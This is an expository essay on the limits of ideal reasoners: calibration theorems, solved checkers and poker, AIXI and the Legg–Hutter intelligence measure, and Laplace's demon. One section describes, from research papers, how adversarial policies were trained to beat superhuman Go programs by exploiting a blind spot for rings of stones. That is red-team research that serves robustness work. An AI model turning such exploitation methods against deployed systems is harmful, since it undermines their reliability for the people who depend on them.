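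Suppose she forecasts the probability of snow each day. A snowy day scores 1 and any other day scores 0, and the discrepancy is the score minus her forecast. If she says 0.7, the discrepancy is 0.3 if it snows and −0.7 if it does not, so by her own forecast its expected value is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.7) = 0. This holds every day, whatever has happened before, so she expects the discrepancies to cancel out. The standard deviation of their average over *n* days is at most 1/(2√*n*), which is 0.05 after 100 days and 0.005 after 10,000. If the forecasts continue forever, she assigns probability 1 to the average tending to zero.

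The forecaster who said "30%" every morning was calibrated over all days, but tests on selected days are harder to pass. In an example from Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014), someone always says 50% in a place where it rains every other day. He would fail a test that looked only at even-numbered days. In 1985 Dawid showed that a Bayesian forecaster is also certain that he will pass every such test whose days a computer program could pick out from earlier weather and the forecasts.

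The same year, David Oakes proved that no forecasting rule is calibrated on every possible sequence, and Dawid gave a different proof. For any rule that turns past weather into a forecast, there is a sequence in which it snows exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. On days with a forecast below 0.5, the discrepancy is more than 0.5, and on all other days it is −0.5 or lower. At least one of these groups contains infinitely many days, and its average discrepancy never tends to zero. The rule and the past weather determine each forecast, so the whole sequence can be written down in advance. The hostile demon who controlled the coin could produce it, but the weather might also follow it by chance.

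In *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, Belot (2013) proved that such failures are typical in a mathematical sense. In topology, a property counts as typical if the second of two players can always force it when they take turns extending a sequence by any finite length. Here the sequence is the weather record. On each turn, the second player makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, and continues until one group's average discrepancy is at least 0.25 in size. For example, if the average discrepancy is zero over 1,000 days with low forecasts, another 1,000 such days, all with snow, will bring it to at least 0.25. The second player can do this on every turn, whatever the first player adds, so at least one group's average never settles at zero. On a typical sequence, every computable forecasting rule fails in this way.

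Sequences can be typical in this sense and still have a total probability of zero. Endless tosses of a fair coin will, with probability 1, come up heads half the time in the long run, so someone who always forecasts 50% will be calibrated. Yet by Belot's result, such sequences are rare. Dawid had already answered an earlier version of the worry by pointing out that any computable Bayesian forecaster assigns a total probability of zero to the sequences that defeat every computable rule. But that answer relies on the forecaster's own credences, which a critic would question. Belot objects that rationality should not require people to be certain of success when they know that successes are rare among the possibilities.

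In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot makes a similar charge of compulsory arrogance against theorems by which Bayesians are certain that they will converge to the truth. In *Bayesian Humility* (2016), Adam Elga replies that a Bayesian can be humble by giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019), Nielsen and Stewart think that some critics have attacked too strong a version of Belot's argument, and that there is a more compelling one.

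A forecaster can also protect her calibration by randomising her forecasts slightly. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a suitable randomised rule is almost sure to be calibrated on any sequence, and according to *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008), randomly rounding the forecasts up or down can be enough. This works only if the weather doesn't depend on the number she draws, and she has to announce numbers that differ slightly from her credences.

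The theorems allow a Bayesian to foresee errors, or even a bad run. If she gives a 90% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and the days are independent, she gives about a 0.2% chance to 20 or more of them staying dry. But she gives permanent miscalibration a credence of exactly 0. Bayes' rule multiplies old credences, so no record to which she gave a positive probability can raise this one. After years of failure she may change her forecasts a great deal, but she will still be certain of long-run success. She could apply Bayes' rule correctly to all her evidence and still be wrong about this for ever. Makinson's author learned to expect mistakes because readers kept finding them, but this forecaster could not learn from corrections to doubt her long-run calibration.

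## Perfect play in poker, checkers and Go

Perfect play has an exact meaning in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player has a best result she can guarantee however well the other plays, and a perfect player uses a strategy that guarantees it. In checkers, that result is a draw. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved this in *Checkers Is Solved* by computing an explicit strategy that never loses with either colour.

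They worked backwards from the end of the game, recording whether each of the 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces was a win, a loss or a draw. They then searched forwards from the opening until the lines they needed led into this database. A strategy must include a reply to every move the opponent might make, but only one reply to each, so most positions never arise. The forward search covered roughly 10<sup>14</sup> of the 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions.

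The resulting player cannot lose, but it is not omniscient about checkers, because the proof does not always show how to win after an opponent makes a losing mistake. Unlike this player, Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest checkers player ever, was fallible, although he lost only three games between 1950 and 1991.

With enough computing power, a checkers player never needs to risk a move that might turn out badly, because the whole board is visible. In poker, opponents' cards are hidden, so the best a player can guarantee is an average result, and even a perfect player will lose many hands.

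### Three-card poker

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, reduced poker to three cards and one bet, which made it small enough to solve completely. Two players, Nora and Sam, each put one unit into the pot and draw one of three cards numbered 1, 2 and 3. Nora acts first and can pass or bet another unit. If she bets, Sam can call by matching her bet, or fold and lose the unit he put in. If she passes, Sam can pass or bet, and if he bets, Nora can call or fold. Unless someone folds, the higher card wins.

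Perfect play here is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better on average by changing only his or her own. Kuhn found many equilibrium strategies for Nora and only one for Sam. This is one such pair:

| Card | Nora | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Bets | Bets after a pass and calls a bet |
| 2 | Passes, then calls a bet 2/3 of the time | Passes after a pass and calls a bet 1/3 of the time |
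| 1 | Bluffs by betting 1/3 of the time; otherwise passes and folds to a bet | Bluffs after a pass 1/3 of the time and folds to a bet |

Nora bluffs just often enough that Sam does equally well by calling or folding with a 2. She bets every 3 and a third of her 1s, so when she bets and Sam has a 2, her card is a 3 three-quarters of the time. If he folds, he loses 1. If he calls, he wins 2 a quarter of the time and loses 2 otherwise, for an average loss of 1. If she bluffed more often, he would do better by always calling, and if she bluffed less often, he would do better by always folding.

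The six possible deals are equally likely, and Nora's average results are as follows.

| Nora's card | Sam's card | Nora's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2/3 |
| 1 | 3 | −4/3 |
| 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | −5/3 |
| 3 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 2 | +4/3 |

These add up to −1/3, so Nora loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand. She is playing perfectly, and no other strategy would do better against Sam's. Kuhn suggests that her disadvantage comes from having to act first.

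Suppose Nora has a 2 and passes, Sam bets, and she calls. Sam turns over a 3, and she loses 2 units when she could have folded and lost 1. Calling would be a blunder if she could see his card. Because she can't, and Sam bets with every 3 and a third of his 1s, she loses 1 unit on average whether she calls or folds. She has to call two-thirds of the time, because if she called less often, Sam could gain by bluffing with every 1. If Sam were known to bluff with half of his 1s, calling would be better than folding, with an average of −2/3 against −1, but it would still lose two times in three. Like Jill's choice of drug A, calling is a good choice that often isn't the best one in hindsight.

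Perfect play in this sense is also rather defensive, because an equilibrium strategy limits Nora's losses against every opponent but may not win as much as possible from a weak one. Suppose Sam mistakenly calls every bet when he has a 2. Nora's equilibrium strategy still loses 1/18 per hand against him, whereas she would win 1/18 per hand if she stopped bluffing. But if Sam noticed and began folding his 2s, she would lose 1/9 per hand, twice her equilibrium loss.

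### Texas hold'em

Heads-up limit hold'em, which has two players and fixed bet sizes, is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. Bowling, Burch and colleagues essentially solved it, a result they first announced in 2015 and describe in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017). Their program played against itself and tracked its regret for each possible action at each decision, meaning how much more that action would have earned. It then chose actions with positive regret more often. After 1,579 passes through the whole game, which took 68.5 days on a cluster of 4,800 processor cores, the two sides' strategies were very close to an equilibrium.

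Bowling and colleagues measured how close by calculating the strategy's exploitability, which is how much it would lose per hand, beyond the game's built-in advantage to either side, to an opponent who knew it completely and always chose the best reply. Its exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind, the game's basic stake. If such an opponent played 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years, he would still have more than one chance in twenty of finishing behind through the luck of the cards. This is what they mean by "essentially" solved. They also proved that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so a perfect player who is not dealing should expect to lose.

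Match results can reveal little about how close a program is to perfect play, as two earlier poker programs show. Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008, but a perfect opponent could have won 235 thousandths of a big blind per hand from it. Professionals typically hope to win about 50 thousandths per hand from a weaker player. Hyperborean 2009, built at the same university a year later, did slightly better than Polaris in matches against the essentially perfect strategy, but a perfect opponent could have won 441 thousandths per hand from it, nearly twice as much as from Polaris.

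Poker programs now play two-player limit hold'em essentially perfectly and are superhuman at the no-limit version, in which players choose how much to bet. In 2018 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported that their program Libratus had beaten top professionals at no-limit hold'em. This shows that Libratus plays better than those professionals, but not how much a perfect opponent could win from it.

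### Defeats of superhuman Go programs

A superhuman player beats the best people but can still fall far short of perfect play, which gives no opponent a way to beat the guaranteed result. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes a comparison of two leading programs for the board game awari with a database of perfect play, which found that they chose correct moves only 82% and 87% of the time. People had thought the programs were almost perfect.

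Go has far too many positions for anyone to build such a database for the full 19 × 19 board, so researchers looked for an opponent that could beat the best program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest program available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself, but the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers began with weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

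Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by creating positions in which KataGo passed too early and ended the game while behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule about passing and trained another adversary, which exploited a different weakness. KataGo would form a large ring of stones and fail to detect that the ring was in danger of capture. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 steps of search per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

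The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game, and often revised that estimate only one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He won even after giving it a head start of nine stones.

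KataGo had complete information about the board, so it misused that information under the strict reading of the information-relative standard. Limited computing power does little to excuse this, because human players can easily learn to defend these rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already added positions with dangerous rings to its training games. For the second, the researchers put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network design. They then trained new attackers against each of the three programs.

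| Defended program | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs helped. Training against a particular attack took little compute and stopped that attack almost completely, and the separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo used 4,096 steps. But each new attacker in the table still won by capturing a ring, with variations that made little difference to human players. Another attacker beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91% of games, at 512 steps, using a new trick that made KataGo needlessly give away two stones. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause, because a program that meets only opponents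 that reason as it does may never learn what it is getting wrong.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat. But KataGo's analysis is still changing, even for the much smaller 9 × 9 board. In the *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), most openings rated as draws in 2024 kept that rating, but the ratings of some other variations changed greatly.

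### Ismail's theorem

Studying KataGo helped its opponents a great deal, but studying a perfect player of a game like Go or two-player poker would not reveal a way to exploit it. Bowling and colleagues put their poker strategy on a website for anyone to inspect, and its exploitability would be the same if everyone had memorised it.

Secrecy can matter more in games where one player's gain is not always the other's loss. The economist Mehmet Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, defines a superhuman general AI as one that outscores a representative human in at least one game, is never outscored in any game, and never plays in a way that experts would judge below average. He proves that no such AI can exist if three assumptions hold:

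- The human has access to the AI's code and so knows its strategy.
- The human is rational and chooses the best reply to that strategy.
- The AI cannot predict what the human will do.

He proves this with a single example, the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, and their total payoff grows as they continue. Suppose there are ten turns, and stopping on turn *n* gives *n* + 1 points to the player who stops and *n* − 1 to the other. If nobody stops, the player who went first gets 12 and the other gets 10. On turn 10, stopping earns 11 points and continuing earns 10, so a player who wants the most points should stop. The other player can foresee this and should stop on turn 9, for 10 points rather than 9. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so the game should end on turn 1 with scores of 2 and 0. In experiments with long centipede games,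 however, most people continue at first and earn much more.

An AI that usually stopped on turn 1 would therefore be below average. If it continues, a human who knows its plan can stop just before it does. For example, if the AI plans to stop on turn 7, she can stop on turn 6 and get 7 points to its 5. The players take each role equally often, and she scores more overall. The AI could avoid this only by predicting her move, which the third assumption rules out.

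The AI may have reasoned well even though she outscored it by 7 points to 5. It would have got only 2 points by stopping on turn 1, so 5 is a good result. Ismail (2024) argues in *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence* that a general AI should be superhuman in games of this kind too, but "superhuman" could reasonably mean earning more than people usually earn, rather than more than its opponent.

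A human can easily meet the rationality assumption in the centipede game, where the best reply is simple to find once she knows the AI's plan. Meeting it would be far harder in Go, where Wang and colleagues used over 2,000 days of computing on a graphics processor to train their ring-capturing adversary.

The access assumption is the most doubtful of the three. Ismail accepts that without it the human would have to guess the AI's strategy, and the AI might be superhuman after all. The AI's owners could keep its code secret. Even with the code, she might need as much computing power as the AI to work out what it would do next, because it can revise its strategy during the game. The assumption also gives her an advantage over the AI. If the AI could read her plan and she could not read its, it could stop one turn before her.

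## AIXI, a reasoner with unlimited computation and limited observation

KataGo could see the whole board when it lost its rings of stones, but it misjudged the position. AIXI, an agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000, has unlimited computation and never overlooks a consequence of its data, but it has to learn what kind of world it is in by acting and observing. It still makes mistakes, even though no agent can be more intelligent by one formal definition.

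### Solomonoff's prior

Any finite record of the past is consistent with many rules. In an example from Shane Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), people taking an intelligence test must say what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, then 58 for *k* = 5. People answer 10 because they prefer the simplest rule that fits, a principle called Occam's razor.

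In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a formula. He treated each rule as a program for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. He gave a program of <i>n</i> bits a weight of 2<sup>−<i>n</i></sup>, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. If the shortest program for the even numbers is 20 bits shorter than the shortest one for the polynomial, it gets 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the weight.

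Suppose the data are a string *x* of 0s and 1s. Solomonoff's prior probability that the data begin with *x* is

ξ(*x*) = Σ<sub>*p*: *U*(*p*) = *x*\*</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>.

*U* is the machine, *p* is a program and ℓ(*p*) is its length. The sum covers every program that makes *U* print a string beginning with *x*, written *x*\*. The probability that the next bit is 1 is ξ(*x*1)/ξ(*x*), where *x*1 is *x* followed by a 1. Both sums exclude programs that got any earlier bit wrong, so the prediction is a weighted vote among the programs that fit all the data, with shorter programs given more weight.

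This predictor can make only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose some program of 1,000 bits prints the whole infinite sequence. Because of that program, ξ(*x*) never falls below 2<sup>−1000</sup>, however long *x* becomes. ξ(*x*) is also the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to the bits that actually came. Each time it gave the actual bit a probability of one half or less, the product at least halved. This can happen at most 1,000 times, so the predictor guesses wrong at most 1,000 times in the whole sequence.

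Solomonoff's bound extends this to worlds that involve chance. Let μₜ be the true probability that bit *t* is 0, given the bits before it, and let ξₜ be the probability that the predictor gives. Let *K*(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. Then

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> **E**[(ξₜ − μₜ)<sup>2</sup>] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × *K*(μ),

where **E** is an average over the sequences that the world might produce, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Hutter, who gives this result in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, notes that it holds up to an additive constant. If *K*(μ) is 1,000, the total expected squared error is at most about 347, over infinitely many predictions. Giving a probability of 50% to a bit that was certain to come adds 0.25 to this total. The total is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero, but the predictor has to make some of them to learn which world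 it is in.

Dawid's Bayesian forecaster was certain of long-run success only according to her own probabilities, but Solomonoff's predictor succeeds in every world whose probabilities a program can compute. Oakes's theorem implies that some sequence still defeats Solomonoff's predictor. No program can print that sequence, because if one could, Solomonoff's bound on prediction error would rule out the defeat.

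Even when the predictor has learned the true probabilities, it cannot foresee chance events. If the data come from a fair coin, it soon gives heads a probability of about 50%, which is correct, but it still guesses wrong half the time. Hutter also limits how many more wrong guesses it can be expected to make than someone who knew the true probabilities from the start. If *K*(μ) is 1,000 and that person would make 300,000 wrong guesses in a million on average, the predictor would make at most about 30,000 more on average.

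### From prediction to action

AIXI adds choices to this method. In each cycle the agent takes an action *a*, and the world returns an observation *o* and a reward *r*, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. A program *q* now stands for a whole world, which takes in actions and gives back observations and rewards. For any complete history, let *w* be the total weight of the worlds that would respond to those actions in exactly that way:

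*w* = Σ<sub>*q*: *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>.

In cycle *k* of a life that lasts *m* cycles, AIXI takes the action

*a*ₖ = arg max<sub>*a*ₖ</sub> Σ<sub>*o*ₖ*r*ₖ</sub> … max<sub>*a*ₘ</sub> Σ<sub>*o*ₘ*r*ₘ</sub> (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × *w*.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. It takes the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life in one possible future, and multiplies this by the weight of the worlds that would produce that future. Each Σ adds up the results over everything the agent might observe in a cycle. Each "max" picks the best action for a later cycle, given what the agent will have observed by then. The "arg max" picks the current action that makes the whole expression largest. Hutter remarks in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that this definition of ideal rational behaviour fits on one line.

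AIXI's formula includes the value of exploration, so it needs no separate instruction to explore. An action that reveals something useful leads to better choices in later cycles, and the later "max" terms count that benefit. Like Jill deciding whether to order a test, AIXI experiments when it expects the information to gain more reward than the experiment gives up.

Legg and Hutter describe a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, one head is the most likely result, with a probability of one half. A good learner starts by guessing one head and changes its guess if past results suggest that the coins are biased. But if the coins are fair, even the best player loses half the rounds on average.

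### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>.

*E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is π's expected total reward in the environment μ, and the factor 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> gives simple environments more weight. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it gets a high reward in chess and little elsewhere. A simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

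Υ is a weighted average of expected rewards, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises expected reward when the weights reflect the lengths of programs, so it gets the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI. The score is therefore not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. Any justification for the measure has to come from the informal definition, which resembles many that psychologists and AI researchers have proposed.

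*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI's top score means no other agent gets a higher average reward across environments under this prior. An agent built for one particular environment can still beat AIXI there, but it will usually do worse in others.

Legg and Hutter deliberately chose to judge intelligence relative to the information available, as one of their examples shows. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for answering "yes" and loses it for answering "no". After a few rounds, an intelligent player says "yes" every time. In the thirteenth round, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes". A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter call this "dumb luck" and maintain that "yes" was the more intelligent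 answer.

AIXI would also answer "yes", unless its observations had included some evidence of the gun. Solomonoff's bound limits the number of errors, but not when they happen or how much harm they do. A rule that holds for twelve rounds and fails in the thirteenth usually takes a longer program than one that always holds, so AIXI gives it less weight until the failure occurs.

### Heaven and hell

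The player in that game could have learned about the gun beforehand from someone who had seen the trick. In another of Hutter's examples, no agent has any evidence to guide its first choice. There are two possible worlds and two actions, 0 and 1. In the first world, an agent that begins with action 0 goes to heaven, where it gets a reward of 1 in every cycle forever, and an agent that begins with action 1 goes to hell, where it never gets a reward. In the second world, the actions have the opposite effects. Later actions make no difference in either world.

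An agent that knew which world it was in would always go to heaven, but without that knowledge, any action it picks would send it to hell in one of the worlds. Tossing a coin only gives it an even chance of heaven in each world. The agent is worse off than Jill, who had a safe drug and might have ordered a test, because it has no safe action and can only learn which world it is in by making the choice.

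AIXI picks the action that leads to heaven in the world with more weight. If the program for the first world is one bit shorter than the program for the second, the first gets twice the weight, and AIXI chooses action 0. If these are the only two worlds, it assigns a two-thirds probability to reaching heaven. No agent can do better on average, but AIXI loses everything if it is in the second world.

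In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter thought it fairer to count this as one wrong decision than as a lifetime of lost rewards, since nobody deserves much blame for a single mistake made with too little information. He expected AIXI's share of wrong decisions, counted this way, to tend to zero in every world that matters, though he had no proof. An agent that errs only in its first cycle has a nearly perfect record of decisions, but it does very badly by the outcome standard because that one mistake leaves it in hell forever.

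The example also shows why no version of Solomonoff's bound limits AIXI's losses. A predictor's mistakes do not alter the sequence, and it always sees the next bit, so it learns from every mistake. AIXI lacks this guarantee because an agent's mistakes can prevent it from observing the rest of its environment.

Mistakes that do no lasting harm can also teach an agent far less than a predictor learns from its own. Suppose an agent faces a lock with about a million combinations (2<sup>20</sup>), one of which earns a reward. Specifying the right combination takes only about 20 bits. A predictor would make only about 20 more wrong guesses on a sequence that was 20 bits more complex, because it sees the right answer after every guess. With the lock, a wrong guess rules out only that combination. Whatever order the agent tries them in, there is a world where the right combination comes last, after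 more than a million failures. Unlimited computation does not help, because the agent can learn which combination is right only by observing the results of its attempts.

Even the highest possible Legg–Hutter score is below 1, because some computable worlds never give any reward, whatever the agent does, and each of them has some weight in the average.

### Bad priors

Whether AIXI went to heaven or hell depended on which world had the shorter program, and a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Researchers long treated this dependence as a technicality. Any universal machine can simulate any other by first running a translation program, so switching machines changes *K* by at most the length of the translator. The limit on the errors of Solomonoff's predictor therefore changes by at most a constant.

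Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI has no protection against a bad choice of prior. For any policy that a program can carry out, such as always doing nothing, they constructed a machine whose prior gives most of its weight to a world that punishes any departure from that policy. In the do-nothing example, this world behaves as AIXI would otherwise expect as long as the agent does nothing, but if the agent ever does anything else, the agent gets no reward from then on.

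Suppose the prior gives this world a credence of 99%, and that rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1. AIXI then expects at most 0.01 from breaking the rule, so if it expects more than that from doing nothing, it will do nothing. It also never finds out whether the threat is real, because while it obeys, the enforcing world and the ordinary ones predict the same observations, and Bayes' rule leaves the credence at 99%.

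Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and it can make AIXI perform worse than chance. Suppose AIXI earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly, but the prior makes it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right. Tossing a coin would get half of them right. If AIXI maximized only its next reward, it would predict well, because the threat of losing later rewards would not affect its choices.

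The Legg–Hutter score depends on the reference machine in the same way. If the examiner uses one machine and AIXI uses a suitably dogmatic one, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Every computable policy, even doing nothing, has some reference machine on which it scores almost as high as AIXI could. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that an agent has maximal intelligence relative to a prior exactly when it maximises expected reward under that prior. AIXI is therefore guaranteed the top score only if the examiner uses the same prior.

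Defenders of the measure can reply that nobody would choose such a strange machine. Legg and Hutter expected in 2007 that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. But it has proved hard to say which machines count as natural. One idea is to require short translation programs between the chosen machine and a standard one. This may not exclude the dogmatic machine, which can imitate an ordinary machine with only about seven extra bits, and the translator in the other direction need not be long if the dogma is simple. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard. Others reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports defining intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

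A dogmatic AIXI makes no calculation errors. It updates by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected value, so it uses its information perfectly relative to its prior. If it still seems stupid, the information-relative standard must also include a criterion for reasonable priors, which the mathematics of AIXI does not provide.

More exploration would help with dogma, because AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not of those it avoids. Leike and Hutter discuss a variant, BayesExp, that sometimes explores even when it expects to do worse as a result. On average over time, its performance approaches the best still possible for it, whichever machine supplied the prior. But it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It may also fall into a trap it can't leave, where the best performance still possible is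 very poor.

### An agent outside its own world

No computer can run AIXI, however fast it is and however long it has. If a program could calculate the predictions of Solomonoff's predictor, another program could print the sequence that defeats them, which Solomonoff's bound rules out. The predictions can't be calculated because no general method can tell whether a program will eventually print another bit or run for ever without doing so. AIXI's formula depends on the same kind of sum, and Leike and Hutter note that no program can reproduce its policy.

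Leike and Hutter show, however, that computable agents can score as close to AIXI as one likes, for example by storing its first thousand or million choices in a table. Someone would have to know those choices to write the table. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settled on the right answer, but could not determine when they had settled. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), AIXI may be harder to compute than that unless one accepts approximately optimal choices.

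AIXI considers only computable worlds and is not computable itself, so none of the worlds it considers contains AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running her. AIXI likewise assumes that nothing in the world can alter how it makes decisions. A real agent that assumed this would be wrong about its own body or hardware, and more computation would not correct the error.

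One repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else, as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this version, joint AIXI, can fail to learn a world that repeats each of its actions back to it. The failure requires a sequence of actions that no program can print, and they do not know whether joint AIXI would ever act that way.

A more successful repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program is likely to do, even if the program consults the same oracle. A program might query the oracle about its own next action and then do the opposite, like the hostile demon with the coin. In such cases the oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random, so the program takes each action half the time. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues,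 2025) uses these oracles to define a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies of ideal agents who are uncertain which of these strategies they face. Each agent can therefore treat the others as ideal agents like itself. When such agents play a known game repeatedly, their play comes close to an equilibrium.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build agents that also learn about themselves from their own actions. In one example, two identical copies of an agent must each cooperate or defect. Each copy gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The standard theory recommends defecting, but these agents cooperate because each takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) extends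 the approach to pure prediction and shows that a predictor with a reflective oracle can match strategies that predict only some of the bits in a sequence. Solomonoff's original predictor can miss even a simple pattern of this kind.

This work removes a source of error, since an agent that cannot represent itself will misjudge any world where its own nature matters. But the new agents start out as ignorant of their surroundings as AIXI does, and they would have to guess between heaven and hell like any other agent. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, which Wyeth and Hutter call its main limitation.

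### Wang's definition

The computer scientist Pei Wang thinks the assumption of unlimited computation disqualifies AIXI as a model of intelligence. He defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) groups Wang's definition with Legg and Hutter's because both describe a relationship between an agent and its environment. The two definitions differ on what an ideal agent would be like.

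Legg and Hutter argue that a definition of intelligence should not require limited resources. If every real system has limited resources, the requirement is superfluous. It would be wrong if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, because it would be odd to deny that machines using it were intelligent. Legg and Hutter add that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

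In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang answers that every theory simplifies, but a theory that leaves out a defining feature of its subject is no longer relevant to that subject. He also denies that a system with limited resources must come to resemble AIXI as its resources grow. An agent that may have to answer at any moment needs ways to decide what to think about, what to forget and when to stop. AIXI needs none of these, so it may be a poor guide to building such an agent.

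Wang accepts that once people know a method that solves a problem and have computers fast enough to run it, solving that problem takes computation but no longer takes intelligence. He thinks this is why people stop calling a task artificial intelligence soon after machines master it, and he considers that fair. On this view, the program that never loses at checkers needs no intelligence to play, although the people who solved the game needed a good deal.

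Wang defines intelligence as a capacity, which a system can keep even when it has no occasion to use it, so his definition doesn't imply that a system becomes less intelligent as it learns. A being that knew everything and could compute everything might still be able to cope with ignorance, but it would never need to, so it would have no use for intelligence in Wang's sense.

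## Laplace's demon and the possibility of complete information

AIXI has unlimited computation but must discover what kind of world it is in. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that would also have complete information. If it knew all the forces in nature and the positions of all things at one moment, and could analyse all that data, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain" to it, and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Later writers called this intellect Laplace's demon. It would be perfect by both standards, because a reasoner that makes the best use of its information is never wrong if that information settles every question.

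The demon needs the exact state of the world at one moment, the laws of nature, and the ability to calculate what follows. The laws must be deterministic, meaning that the state at one time fixes the state at every other time. The state has to include velocities as well as positions. A ball 20 metres up hits the ground after about two seconds if someone drops it, and after about four if someone throws it upwards at 15 metres per second. *Strong Determinism* (2022) lists a further requirement, certain mathematical conditions at infinity. Newton's laws set no limit on speed, so without such conditions a body could arrive from infinitely far away in a finite time, and the present state would contain no sign of it.

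### A demon inside the world

Any real predictor is part of the world it predicts, so it would have to find all this out, unlike an imagined observer outside the universe who already has it. It would have to infer the laws from its observations, and any finite set of observations fits more than one law, just as 2, 4, 6, 8 fits more than one formula. It might find the true laws without ever being certain of them.

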